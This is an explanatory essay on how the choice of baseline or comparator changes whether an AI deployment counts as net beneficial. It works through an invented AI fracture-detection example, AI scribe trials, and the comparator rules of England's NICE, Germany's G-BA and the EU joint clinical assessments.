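# Choosing the baseline for judging whether an AI deployment is net beneficial

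## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict

An AI deployment is net beneficial if its benefits outweigh its harms and costs. People measure each of these by comparing the deployment with something else, called the baseline. For example, a diagnostic tool might miss fewer diagnoses than doctors working alone, a self-driving car might crash more often than human drivers, and a product might cost less than a competing one. Changing the baseline can turn a benefit into a harm even if the AI system stays the same.

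Medicine has long experience with this problem. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the process of judging whether a drug, device or test is worth adopting or paying for. The public bodies that carry it out have written rules for choosing a comparator, the specific alternative that a study or assessment uses as its baseline. Research on AI has much less guidance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, describes a field with almost no agreed standards, where researchers use even the word "baseline" for two different things.

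### One tool, four baselines

In this invented example, a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays a year of patients who may have broken a bone. A junior doctor reads them with the help of an AI tool that marks suspected fractures, and together they miss 60 fractures a year. The table compares this arrangement with three others the hospital could have chosen and with perfect accuracy.

| Baseline | Fractures missed per year | The AI tool, with 60 missed |
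|---|---|---|
| No same-day reading | 200 | avoids 140 misses |
| Junior doctor alone (the hospital's current practice) | 100 | avoids 40 misses |
| Junior doctor plus a radiographer's second look (recommended in guidelines) | 50 | causes 10 more misses |
| Perfect reading | 0 | falls short by 60 |

All four results are correct. A salesperson could advertise 140 prevented misses a year and a critic could complain of 10 extra ones, and both would be working from the same data. (The count leaves out false alarms and money, and costs can change which option looks best.)

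The same example illustrates three terms from the debate about AI risk. Absolute risk is the total, with no baseline subtracted, which here is 60 missed fractures. Marginal risk is what the tool adds relative to a stated baseline, so it is minus 40 against current practice and plus 10 against the recommended second look. A marginal risk figure is incomplete without its baseline. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Here, the junior doctor's misses fall from 100 to 60.

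The word *uplift* is used inconsistently, though. In AI safety research it often means help with harmful tasks, such as building weapons, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites an OpenAI document that uses it for the change from one model version to the next. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes that people improved, and sometimes they get worse.

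### Only one of the two outcomes happens

Once the hospital has installed the tool, nobody can watch the same year go by without it. That unobserved year is the counterfactual: what would have happened without the deployment. The statistician Paul Holland set out the difficulty in a form that researchers still use. For Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, an effect is always relative to some alternative cause. Write *u* for one patient, *t* for a reading with the tool and *c* for a reading under the comparator. The patient then has two potential outcomes, Y<sub>t</sub>(u) and Y<sub>c</sub>(u), and the effect of the tool on that patient is

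Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

An effect is defined relative to a comparator, so it is undefined without one. Each patient gets either *t* or *c*, so we can never observe both outcomes for the same patient. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't also spend that year on the old one.

There are two ways round it, and both rest on assumptions. One is to argue that two cases are alike enough to stand in for each other. Someone who flicks a light switch trusts that the room would have stayed dark otherwise. The hospital could try something similar by asking a second junior doctor to read the stored images without the tool, which works as far as the two doctors are interchangeable. The other way is to give up on the individual patient and estimate an average over many:

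T = E(Y<sub>t</sub>) − E(Y<sub>c</sub>).

E is the average over the whole population, and the two averages come from different patients. In the invented hospital, the chance of a missed fracture is 0.6% per X-ray with the tool and 1% under current practice, so T is minus 0.4 percentage points, or four fewer misses per thousand X-rays. If *c* is instead the radiographer's second look, T is plus 0.1 percentage points.

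The groups with and without the tool have to be alike in every other way that matters, and the standard way to achieve this is a randomised trial. The trial assigns the tool by chance so that sicker patients or keener doctors don't end up concentrated in one group. Outcomes in the group without the tool then show roughly how the other group would have fared without it.

An average hides how many patients the tool harmed. A net saving of 40 misses could mean that the tool caught 40 fractures and lost none, or that it caught all 100 that the doctor alone would have missed but led the doctor to overlook 60 others. A doctor who takes "do no harm" literally will want to know which. Some formal definitions of harm are meant to capture this difference by considering whether a person would have been better off under another decision. These definitions also need a baseline. The one in *The Limits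 of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of a decision against a default decision, d<sub>0</sub>, which somebody has to specify.

With more than two options, this way of counting can go in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and yet C is more harmful than A. Simply counting who is worse off can produce this pattern, as it does with three equally large groups of patients. The first does best on C, then B, then A; the second on B, then A, then C; the third on A, then C, then B. Two thirds are worse off on A than on B, two thirds are worse off on B than on C, and two thirds are worse off on C than on A, so the verdict depends on which two treatments are compared. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, the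 average value of their outcomes, which cannot produce a circle. Neither can the miss counts in the X-ray example, since 50 misses are better than 60 and 60 are better than 100, whatever the order of comparison. This is a good reason to calculate net benefit from totals or averages and to report newly caused harms next to the result.

### A starting measurement is not a comparison group

Researchers use "baseline" to mean either a measurement of the same people before they get the tool or a group of people who don't get it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that the first cannot replace the second. A trial of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes, shows how much the difference can matter. The trial took place at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the figures come from UCLA Health's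 announcement, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

Doctors who got an AI scribe, Nabla, reduced their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. They saved 41 seconds, or 15%, compared with their own starting point. But the control group, who carried on as usual, also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. Those 18 seconds are the best available guess at what the doctors with the scribe would have saved anyway, so the scribe accounts for about 23 of their 41 seconds. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a 9.5% reduction relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%.

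The second scribe in the trial, Microsoft's DAX, did worse, at 1.7% below the control group, a gap that chance could easily produce. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of research on AI scribes in everyday use, describes an earlier before-and-after study in which 19 clinicians using DAX spent 28.8% less time on documentation per visit. The lack of a control group shouldn't be blamed for the whole difference between the two results, because selecting heavy users can also produce a large reduction. Those 19 clinicians turned DAX on in more than 60% of their visits, whereas the doctors in the UCLA trial used it in about a third.

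The review also describes a study of 3,442 physicians, in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. Scribe users saved 30 seconds per note compared with their own starting time, but only 12 seconds more than non-users did. Even the 12-second estimate is uncertain, because the two groups already differed at the start.

A before-and-after figure can change even if the tool has no effect. People get better with practice. Other changes, such as new software or a quieter season, can happen in the same months. And if a manager gives the tool to the slowest staff, they will speed up partly because a more ordinary month tends to follow a very bad one, an effect called regression to the mean.

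Starting measurements still help researchers check whether two groups began alike and judge whether people have changed. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the usefulness of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus a reference state. That reference state is the person's capability before ever using the system when measuring lasting change, or their unassisted capability at the same moment when measuring immediate help.

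The two baselines can give different results. Suppose that after a year with the tool, the junior doctors in the invented hospital have lost practice and now miss 120 fractures when they read alone. The tool avoids 60 misses compared with their unaided reading today, but only 40 compared with last year's figure or with a similar group of doctors who never had the tool and still miss 100. The extra 20 are misses that the tool now prevents but also caused, because the doctors lost practice while using it.

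### Whose question each figure answers

A hospital manager who is thinking of buying the tool wants to know what will change, so the baseline is current practice and the result is 40 fewer misses. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) defends this choice in general, arguing that a model has to beat what the organisation does now, which may be a rule of thumb, an informal bias or nothing at all. Without that baseline, it argues, critics can keep raising the standard for "good enough" and no system ever gets used. The paper adds that many organisations resist writing down their current practice because it is embarrassing to look at.

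The manager's baseline includes only what the hospital already does, so a manager who stops at 40 never finds out that a radiographer would have saved 50. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with a scoring sheet that requires outside assessors to ask whether an AI system outperforms both the status quo and simpler alternatives without AI. On missed fractures, the X-ray tool would outperform the status quo but not the radiographer.

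For a regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the tool in place of the second look that guidelines recommend, the relevant baseline is the recommended service rather than this hospital's current practice. Compared with that service, the tool causes 10 extra misses a year. If the regulator were deciding whether hospitals may add the tool to the second look, none of the four figures would apply, because nobody has measured that combination.

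The comparison with perfect reading is most useful to the developer's engineers, who can look at each of the sixty remaining misses and ask why it happened. It doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy, because no hospital can hire a perfect reader and every real option in the table would fail.

A patient wants to know how much the tool helps on a single visit. At three in the morning, in a hospital where nobody would otherwise look at the image until the next day, the tool cuts the chance of a missed fracture from 2% to 0.6%, and the figure of 140 is the right one. On a weekday afternoon with a junior doctor on duty, the same patient gains much less. A patient who has read the guidelines may instead ask why there is no radiographer.

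### What would happen and what ought to be offered

More data, even a careful count of the hospital's misses, would not settle whether to judge the tool against the service patients get or the service they should get.

The same problem arises in the theory of coercion, because a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, and that requires a baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines in 1969: the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. The same proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beaten or enslaved. Nozick proposed using the baseline that the person receiving the proposal prefers, and critics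 objected to letting so much depend on a preference. Applied to the X-rays, Nozick's rule would use whichever baseline the patients prefer, 100 or 50. Their choice is easy to guess, and the tool would come out slightly worse than that baseline.

The medical term *standard of care* covers both baselines. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary defines it as treatment that experts accept as proper and that health professionals widely use. Often one treatment meets both criteria. In the invented hospital, accepted practice and common practice differ, so "we compared the tool with the standard of care" could mean either that the tool avoided 40 misses or that it caused 10.

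The possible baselines differ most where ordinary care is very poor. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* describes a study of how to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies in a country where the drugs for it are not routinely available. In practice, the local standard is no treatment. A placebo control group would match that standard but would still be unacceptable, because an effective treatment exists and the mothers should have it. A more generous option is the standard that local public health experts agree on, but the paper notes that the health system may be unable to maintain it after the study ends. Similarly, if the invented hospital has no radiographers for the night shift, its night patients will not get the care that results in 50 misses a year, whatever the guidelines recommend.

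American courts face the same choice when they decide whether a doctor's care was good enough. *Regarded as Competent* examines a new wording of the legal standard, care that similar providers regard as competent, and finds that lawyers can read it in more than one way. On one reading, the test is what providers in fact accept, so a hospital can defend skipping the second look as long as its peers skip it too. On another, the test is what providers could justifiably accept given the evidence, so common practice is no defence once the evidence shows that it exposes patients to foreseeable harm that a competent provider would avoid. Under that reading, a hospital that knows about the 50 extra misses and has a radiographer free would find it hard to defend letting a junior doctor read alone.

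## How health agencies choose what a new treatment is compared with

An agency that decides which drugs a health service pays for has to choose a comparator in advance, whereas courts can argue about what counts as competent care after a patient has been harmed. The company selling the drug often prefers a different comparator from the one the agency chooses. England and Germany both have written rules for this choice. Both start from the care patients ordinarily get, but they differ in what evidence they let a company use and in what happens when that evidence is missing.

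### England's procedure for drugs

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England must fund. NICE (2022) sets out the procedure in a manual, last updated on 31 March 2026.

A NICE evaluation starts with the scope, a document that defines the question to be answered. The scope lists every potentially relevant comparator that is established practice in the NHS, and at this stage NICE would rather include too many than too few. The list can include cheap generic copies of a drug as well as the branded version. Where patients receive several treatments in turn, NICE may compare whole sequences.

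NICE then consults interested parties on the draft scope, normally for 28 days. They include patient groups, doctors' organisations, the company whose drug is under review and the companies that make the comparators, so the firms with the most to lose from a missing comparator can point it out.

NICE leaves some treatments off the list of comparators even if many patients take them. Under managed access, the NHS pays for a promising drug for a limited time while the company collects more evidence. NICE doesn't count such a drug as established practice, so the next drug isn't compared with one that is still being evaluated. As a result, the official comparator can differ from what a patient would have received that year. When the managed access period ends and NICE reassesses the drug, it updates the scope to match current care.

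A committee then chooses the most appropriate comparators from the list. It considers five things:

- what the NHS in England ordinarily does
- how the condition develops in people who get no suitable treatment
- what existing NICE guidance recommends
- whether the comparator is itself good value
- whether regulators have approved the comparator for this use

The first normally guides the choice. The fourth causes the most trouble, because doctors sometimes get used to a treatment that is a poor use of money.

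NICE measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. It usually regards a drug as good value below £25,000 per QALY gained, and wants an increasingly strong case above £35,000. Suppose an old drug costs £1,000 per patient, and doctors have gradually switched to one that costs £31,000 and adds only 0.1 QALYs. A new drug then becomes available that costs £33,000 and adds another 0.2 QALYs. Compared with the drug doctors now use, the new drug costs £10,000 per QALY gained, well below the £25,000 threshold. Compared with the old drug, it costs about £107,000 per QALY gained, and NICE would be very unlikely to accept it.

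Under the manual's rule for this situation, the committee first looks at an incremental analysis, which ranks the options by cost and compares each with the next best one. It then decides whether the poor-value practice can stay as a comparator. The case for keeping it is stronger if other NICE guidance recommends it, or if it is so embedded that doctors will keep using it until a new technology replaces it. In the example, the decision on the new drug depends largely on whether doctors could be persuaded to return to the cheap one.

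Doctors also treat many patients with drugs that no regulator has approved for their condition, which is known as off-label use. NICE accepts these drugs as comparators if they are part of established practice. Often no company is willing to take a long-standing treatment through the approval process, so allowing only approved drugs would leave out some of the most common care. The committee does consider the amount and quality of evidence for the unapproved use, particularly on safety.

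Current care also affects how much weight NICE gives to the QALYs a new drug adds. NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions, and it measures severity by how much future health these people lose under standard NHS care. Suppose people of the same age in the general population can expect 20 more QALYs, and patients on current care can expect 7. The shortfall is 13, so NICE counts each QALY the new drug adds as 1.2. If patients on current care could expect 9 QALYs, the shortfall would be 11 and the drug would get no extra weight. Underestimating the benefits of current care therefore makes the new drug's gain look larger and may also give that gain extra weight.

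### Devices, software and doing nothing

NICE has a separate manual for devices, diagnostic tests and digital tools. Under this manual, the comparator can be established NHS practice, an option recommended in existing guidance from NICE or other bodies, or "no activity" if nothing is done at present.

If NHS hospitals in general worked like the invented hospital with the X-ray tool, an assessor could use three of the four baselines in the hospital's table. The junior doctor alone is established practice, and the radiographer's second look qualifies because guidelines recommend it. "No activity" could be the right description for night patients. The assessor couldn't use perfect reading, because nobody practises or recommends it.

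The manual also requires an accurate description of current care, including delays, variation between hospitals and difficulty in getting an appointment. This matters for a tool whose main advantage is speed, because an assessor who assumes that a radiologist is always available within the hour will underestimate its benefit.

NICE normally excludes the technology under assessment from the comparator, even if some hospitals already use it. Otherwise it would be comparing the technology partly with itself. The exceptions are assessments of different ways to deliver existing care, such as using a new threshold for an old test.

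In January 2025, NICE allowed urgent care services to use four AI tools for detecting fractures (BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert) while the companies gather more evidence. NICE compared using the tools with having a health professional read the X-ray without AI, so the assessment doesn't show whether a second human reader would help more than the AI tools.

A similar comparator led to the opposite result for software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. In September 2023, NICE wanted to know whether specialists read the X-rays of patients referred by their GP better with the software than without it. There was no suitable evidence on those patients, so NICE asked for more research before hospitals adopt the software routinely. The software's accuracy on its own would not have answered the question, because the NHS's alternative was a specialist reading the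 X-ray without it.

The permission to use the fracture tools is provisional. NICE now calls this type of decision early-use guidance and reserves it for technologies with limited evidence, little or no current use and the potential to meet a serious need. It contacts the companies six months after publication to check that they have started collecting data, and it can withdraw a recommendation if the new evidence won't resolve the main uncertainties.

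### Germany's appropriate comparator therapy

In Germany, health insurers pay for a new drug as soon as regulators have approved it, so the assessment affects the price rather than access. Ivandic (2014) describes the process in *Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England*. The company submits a dossier, and the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) usually examines it and recommends a rating. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which represents doctors, hospitals and insurers, makes the final decision. The company and the insurers' association then negotiate a price that takes account of the added benefit and the comparator's cost.

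G-BA also chooses the comparator, which German law calls the "appropriate comparator therapy". IQWiG's *What is the appropriate comparator therapy* explains that this consists of one or more treatments that are common and appropriate in the field. It does not have to be a drug and can be observation without active treatment.

A federal regulation, the *Arzneimittel-Nutzenbewertungsverordnung* (2010), sets the criteria. G-BA must follow the international standards of evidence-based medicine. The comparator must be appropriate according to generally accepted medical knowledge. Preferably, it has also proved itself in practice and has trials measuring outcomes that matter. If several treatments are equally appropriate, the company can show an added benefit over any one of them. Drugs of the same class are all compared with the same treatment, so that no company gets an easier test than its direct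 competitors.

G-BA's *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über Änderungen der Verfahrensordnung* (2024), an amendment to its rules of procedure, requires the committee to consider the actual care situation as it would be without the new drug. This wording is close to the definition of a counterfactual. The amendment also lists supportive care, palliative treatment and watchful waiting as possible comparators.

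It also opens the door to off-label treatments. When Ivandic compared the two countries, a drug had to have approval for the condition before it could be a German comparator. Now G-BA can make an exception if the off-label use is part of the standard treatment in actual care and one of these conditions holds:

- the new drug is the first to get approval for the condition
- according to accepted medical knowledge, doctors should as a rule prefer the off-label use to the approved drugs
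- the same is true for a relevant group of patients

Bochat and Kotowa, in *Consideration of Off-Label Therapies as Appropriate Comparator Therapy in Early Benefit Assessments*, looked at four cases from July 2023 to May 2025. G-BA accepted off-label comparators in three of them. For dupilumab, a treatment for an inflammation of the oesophagus, it relied on guidelines and long clinical experience. It refused in the fourth case, the prostate cancer drug talazoparib, because doctors would not routinely prefer the off-label treatments to the approved ones. Bochat and Kotowa, who work for a consultancy, complain that there are no fixed criteria for when an off-label treatment is preferable. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often G-BA accepts such comparators, but the talazoparib case shows a difference from England. A NICE committee can accept an unapproved treatment because it is established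 practice, but when an approved treatment exists, G-BA also needs a medical reason to prefer the unapproved one.

Sometimes a drug seems to have no comparator. GE Healthcare sold the only approved drug in a particular field and challenged a decision on the drug's price in court. CMS (2023), the law firm that represented the company, reports that the Federal Social Court ruled in GE Healthcare's favour on 22 February 2023, holding that without an appropriate comparator there was no legal basis for either the benefit assessment or the price regulation.

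The victory exposed an odd incentive, since a drug without competitors would have been exempt from an assessment required of every other new drug. Within weeks, G-BA (2023) commented on a bill to close the gap. It thought the court had misunderstood the law, and it read the new wording as clarifying that every approved drug must be assessed, even if no specific alternative exists. In that case, watchful waiting or supportive care can serve as the baseline.

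### When the company's trial used something else

In Germany, the company has to prove a treatment's added benefit, and G-BA has no duty to look for evidence. This is awkward for a company that has already tested its treatment against something other than the comparator G-BA chose.

The *Arzneimittel-Nutzenbewertungsverordnung* offers one way out, an indirect comparison. Suppose that the new drug N and the official comparator C have never been in the same trial, but that each has been in a trial against placebo, P. If *d* is the difference in outcomes between two treatments, then

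d(N, C) = d(N, P) − d(C, P).

For example, if N prevents 10 relapses per hundred patients compared with placebo and C prevents 7, then N prevents an estimated 3 more than C. The subtraction is sound only if the two trials had similar patients and were run in similar ways. Ivandic found that the German bodies reject indirect comparisons that lack a common comparator such as P, because differences between the patients could explain the whole result.

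If the indirect comparison fails too, the verdict is that added benefit is not proven. The regulation has a separate category for drugs that are less beneficial than the comparator. "Not proven" can therefore apply to a drug that is better than the comparator but that the company tested against the wrong treatment.

The heart drug ticagrelor got both a good and a bad verdict in this way. In its main trial, PLATO, 18,624 patients took aspirin with either ticagrelor or an older drug, clopidogrel. Over a year, 9.8% of the ticagrelor group had a heart attack or a stroke or died of a vascular cause, compared with 11.7% of the clopidogrel group.

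In December 2011, G-BA compared the same drug, ticagrelor, with different treatments for different patients. For people with unstable angina or one type of heart attack (NSTEMI), it chose clopidogrel with aspirin, the comparator used in the PLATO trial, and found a considerable added benefit. For people with another type (STEMI) whose doctors had reopened the artery with a balloon or stent, it chose a newer drug, prasugrel, with aspirin. PLATO had no prasugrel group, and G-BA found no proof of added benefit for most of these patients.

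England's agency, NICE, is more tolerant of missing comparisons. According to Ivandic, NICE asked for any evidence that might be relevant. It expected companies to use models to fill gaps, including gaps in the choice of comparator, and then to test how much the result depended on the assumptions. The German bodies relied mainly on trials of the highest quality and didn't model. Details have changed since Ivandic's 2014 account, but there is still a trade-off between missing a real benefit, as the German approach can, and accepting one that exists only in the model, as the English approach can.

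Companies can ask G-BA which comparator to use before they start their main trials. The advice can go out of date, because a trial takes years and a better treatment may arrive in the meantime. vfa's *Zweckmäßige Vergleichstherapie*, a position paper from the German drug industry, calls for more reliability and describes the comparator as central to the whole procedure. A paper before the Bayerischer Landtag, the Bavarian parliament, contains draft wording to protect companies that followed G-BA's original advice in their trials, but only if the original comparator is still a standard treatment. That seems a fair compromise, because a company can't restart a five-year trial every time practice changes, but patients and insurers need to know how a drug compares with current treatments.

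### One drug and many countries

The European Union can't take a single country's usual care as the baseline, because its members have carried out joint clinical assessments of new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapy, since January 2025. According to Malmenas (2026) in *Countdown to JCA*, selected high-risk devices joined in June 2026, drugs for rare diseases follow in January 2028, and all remaining medicines by 2030.

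Each assessment starts with a survey of the national agencies. According to the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026), they say what they would want to compare the drug with, based on guidelines, expert advice and their own earlier decisions. Two of the agencies, the assessor and the co-assessor, merge the answers into a common list of questions known as PICOs, for population, intervention, comparator and outcomes. If patients get chemotherapy in one country, a targeted drug in a second and no active treatment in a third, the list may need three questions where a national agency would have asked one.

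The first joint assessment was of tovorafenib, a drug for a slow-growing brain tumour in children. Ireland's agency led the work, and IQWiG was co-assessor, according to NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026). The European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026) appeared on 9 June 2026.

Kapusniak, in *From Eight PICOs to One*, counts eight PICOs in this assessment. There may be fewer than eight comparators, because the same treatment can appear in several questions about different patients. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment of Tovorafenib* reports that the eight questions covered three groups of patients. Six of the questions had no comparative data, and the assessors excluded another.

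The one comparison left was for children over one whose tumour has the BRAF V600E mutation. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes first joint clinical assessment on tovorafenib* reports that it was an indirect comparison with the drugs dabrafenib and trametinib in combination. The main trial of tovorafenib had no control group. The assessors warned of major uncertainties and said readers should not necessarily take the results as effects of the treatment.

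*EU Joint Clinical Assessment of Tovorafenib* suggests that eight questions may have been too many for a rare disease, and that joint assessments may be more useful for drugs with large trials and accepted comparators. But the seven unanswered questions are still useful, because national agencies in countries where doctors use one of the missing comparators now know that nobody has shown whether tovorafenib is better. A shorter list would have hidden this without producing any new data.

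The next two assessments, of the cancer drugs lurbinectedin and tarlatamab, went much better. Walker, in *Second and third Joint Clinical Assessments published, addressing all Member State PICOs*, reports comparative evidence for every question. Tarlatamab's assessment had seven questions across four groups of patients, almost as many questions as tovorafenib's, according to pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*. So the number of questions can't have been the main problem with the first assessment. The lack of a control group in tovorafenib's main trial is a better explanation.

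Differences between countries' comparators remain a common difficulty. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment in Oncology* (2026), a review of the first 18 months, identifies variation in the choice of comparator as a theme in 11 cases, and proposals for indirect comparisons or control data from outside the trial in 13. The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments* (2026) reports that members had started 18 joint assessments by June 2026. The sixth report, on an ovarian cancer treatment, was out by the start of December, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias con el foco en medicamentos* (2026).

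The joint reports inform national decisions on funding and price but don't replace them. Germany, for example, has used the first one in its own procedure, as G-BA's *Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln* announced. This division of labour makes sense because Ireland and Germany can assess together whether a drug shrinks tumours more than chemotherapy does. Whether chemotherapy is the right comparison, however, depends on what patients in each country would otherwise get.

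### What is usually done or the best that could be done

All these agencies tend to compare a new treatment with usual care, though each with qualifications. In Germany the comparator has to be appropriate as well as common, so a widely used treatment shouldn't be chosen if the evidence is against it. NICE may keep such a treatment as a comparator if doctors won't stop using it. These differences reflect a disagreement about what the baseline is for.

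The argument for comparing a new treatment with usual care is that patients will get usual care if the agency rejects the treatment. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the agency's decision. A better alternative doesn't help patients if nobody provides it. In the invented hospital, if a manager rejects the X-ray tool because a radiographer would be better, but then doesn't hire one, the hospital misses 40 more fractures a year than it would have with the tool.

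The main argument for comparing a new treatment with the best available care is that usual care includes old mistakes. If a new drug only has to beat a poor treatment that doctors use out of habit, the health service can pay a high price for a benefit that an older, cheaper treatment already offers. NICE reminds its committees that money spent on a new technology may displace care for other patients. A company that can succeed by beating a weak treatment also has little reason to test its drug against a strong one, so doctors may never find out whether the new drug is better than the strong treatment.

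Much of this disagreement is really about a prediction. Let *p* be the chance that the invented hospital would introduce the radiographer's second look if it turned the tool down. It would miss 50 fractures a year with the second look and 100 without it, so the expected number of misses after a refusal is

50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 50p.

With the tool, the hospital misses 60, so using the tool is better than refusing it as long as *p* is below 0.8. Supporters of usual care tend to assume that *p* is close to zero, while supporters of best care tend to assume it is close to one. In a hospital that has ignored the guidelines for years, *p* is more likely to be close to zero.

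Supporters of best care reasonably reply that *p* depends partly on the decision itself. A hospital that has just bought an AI tool may feel it has dealt with missed fractures and drop the idea of a second look for good. An agency that keeps accepting poor practice as the baseline also removes some of the pressure to improve that practice. If the agency has the power to recommend the second look, it doesn't have to guess what would follow a refusal, because it can assess both options and recommend the better one.

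The right baseline therefore depends on what the decision-maker controls. A decision-maker who can only accept or reject a single product should compare it with what would happen after a rejection, which is usually current practice. If they can also bring about the better alternative, they should include it in the comparison. NICE is often in this second position, and its rule on poor-value practice fits this reasoning fairly well, because the rule depends on whether doctors would really stop the practice. But a company with an expensive new drug can easily claim that doctors would never stop. A committee could check this claim against prescribing records from the last time NICE advised doctors to stop using something.

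## Listing the alternatives to an AI deployment and comparing them together

A hospital that could hire a radiographer or buy an AI tool has to compare both, and it usually has other options too. Health economists call setting up such a comparison *problem structuring*. It comes before any calculation, and people tend to rush it. Faria, in *Problem Structuring in Economic Evaluation*, cites a review of 38 British evaluations of diagnostic tests, only 19 of which gave reasons for leaving options out. Similarly, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, many tools for responsible AI concentrate on technical stages such as statistical modelling and neglect the value proposition, which is the case for having the system at all.

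### Who decides, for whom and for how long

Which alternatives to compare depends on who is deciding and what they want to know. Canada's guidelines, as Faria describes them, distinguish two situations. An agency deciding whether to pay for a new technology should compare it with whatever it would replace. An agency looking for the most efficient way to manage a condition should compare everything available. A hospital manager with £60,000 to spend on reducing missed fractures is in the second situation, even if the subject came up only because an AI company visited.

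The assessment should cover the people who will get the tool in practice, who may differ from the people in the developer's study. If the developer tested a fracture tool only on adults, nobody knows how well it reads the X-rays of children who come to the emergency department. NICE once restricted its recommendation of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, to the kinds of patients in the drug's trial because it doubted that the results applied to others.

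Different groups of patients can also have different baselines. The invented hospital's night and daytime patients do, so buying the tool for nights only is a separate option. The number of groups grows quickly. One evaluation of hepatitis C drugs had 14 groups, and splitting the patients into two age bands would have made 28. Faria recommends separate groups only where costs or outcomes are likely to differ in important ways and treating the groups differently would be ethical and practical.

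Some effects fall on people outside the target group. For example, a radiographer who checks images for the emergency department has less time for other patients. Faria quotes a "rule of reason" from a panel of American experts, under which analysts may leave out effects they expect to be trivial, as long as they say so and explain why.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) sets a standard period of 10 years for assessing most proposals and 60 years for infrastructure such as roads. Government departments must follow this guidance when they propose significant public spending. It allows a shorter period for something like a five-year IT contract, but the assessment should then include the cost of moving to another system at the end. That cost is easy to forget with an AI tool that staff have built their routines around.

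### What to put on the list

| Alternative | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| No service | Nobody reads the X-ray on the same day |
| Current practice | The junior doctor reads it alone |
| Current practice, improved with the same money | A radiographer gives a second look on the shifts with the most misses |
| A simpler tool without AI | A rule-based alert tells the doctor to look again if, say, the patient can't put weight on the leg |
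| Another AI system | A competing fracture detector |
| The same AI with a different human role | The tool reads alone, or the doctor sees only the images it flags |
| Waiting | The hospital carries on as it is and buys the next version |

The "no service" alternative needs its own description of what happens to the patient. Faria points out that doing nothing about a disease can mean giving no treatment until a crisis, or watching the patient and treating as soon as the disease gets worse. A new drug looks better compared with the first than with the second. The hospital's figure of 200 misses without same-day reading is based on the assumption that somebody looks at the image the next day. If nobody ever looked, the tool would seem more valuable.

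Assessors most easily overlook the option of spending the same money on improving current practice, since no company sells it. Without it, they can't tell how much of a benefit comes from the AI and how much would have come from any extra £40,000. The simpler tool has a similar purpose. The *Green Book* calls for a "do minimum" option that achieves the objectives and nothing more, so that assessors can judge whether the extra features of the other options are worth having.

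AI systems and people can work in sequence as well as side by side, and the order matters. The most accurate biopsy method for prostate cancer is too expensive for routine use. Faria describes how two cheaper, less accurate tests used in sequence do better than either alone, at a fraction of the cost of that biopsy. An AI tool followed by a doctor may work in the same way, but somebody has to measure how well the two perform together. Nobody can test every sequence, either. An evaluation of seven psoriasis drugs had 13,699 possible sequences of one to seven drugs.

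Waiting can be better than buying now if the contract is long. Suppose next year's version of the AI tool will miss 40 fractures a year instead of 60 for the same fee, and the company offers only a five-year contract without upgrades. Buying now means 5 × 60 = 300 misses over five years. If the junior doctor works without the tool for a year and the hospital then buys the new version, the total is 100 + 4 × 40 = 260, and the hospital saves a year's fee. With a one-year contract, the hospital could buy now and switch to the new version next year, for a total of 60 + 4 × 40 = 220. The hospital may therefore gain more from negotiating the length of the contract than from deliberating over when to buy.

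The forecast of 40 could easily be wrong. The break-even point, or "switching value" in the *Green Book*'s terms, is 50 misses a year. Waiting leads to fewer misses than the five-year contract as long as the new version stays below that. Canada's guidelines recommend including technologies that will probably arrive soon. Faria explains that otherwise the first product on the market can win approval even if it is worse value than the ones that follow. But studies of a future product may not have results yet, and a company's promise about its next version is weak evidence.

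The UK government recommends looking for overlooked options by splitting a proposal into scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding, and listing several choices under each. In the hospital, the scope could be nights or the whole day, and the solution could be a radiographer or an AI tool. Combining these choices gives options such as a radiographer by day and the AI tool by night, which neither an AI company nor a staffing agency is likely to suggest.

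### How governments define the baseline

The *Green Book*'s baseline is "business as usual", the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal doesn't go ahead. It includes what people and organisations would do for themselves and what public bodies would do with the money they already have, so it isn't the same as doing nothing. Business as usual is therefore a forecast. If the invented hospital has already booked training that will cut the junior doctors' misses from 100 to 90 next year, next year's baseline is 90.

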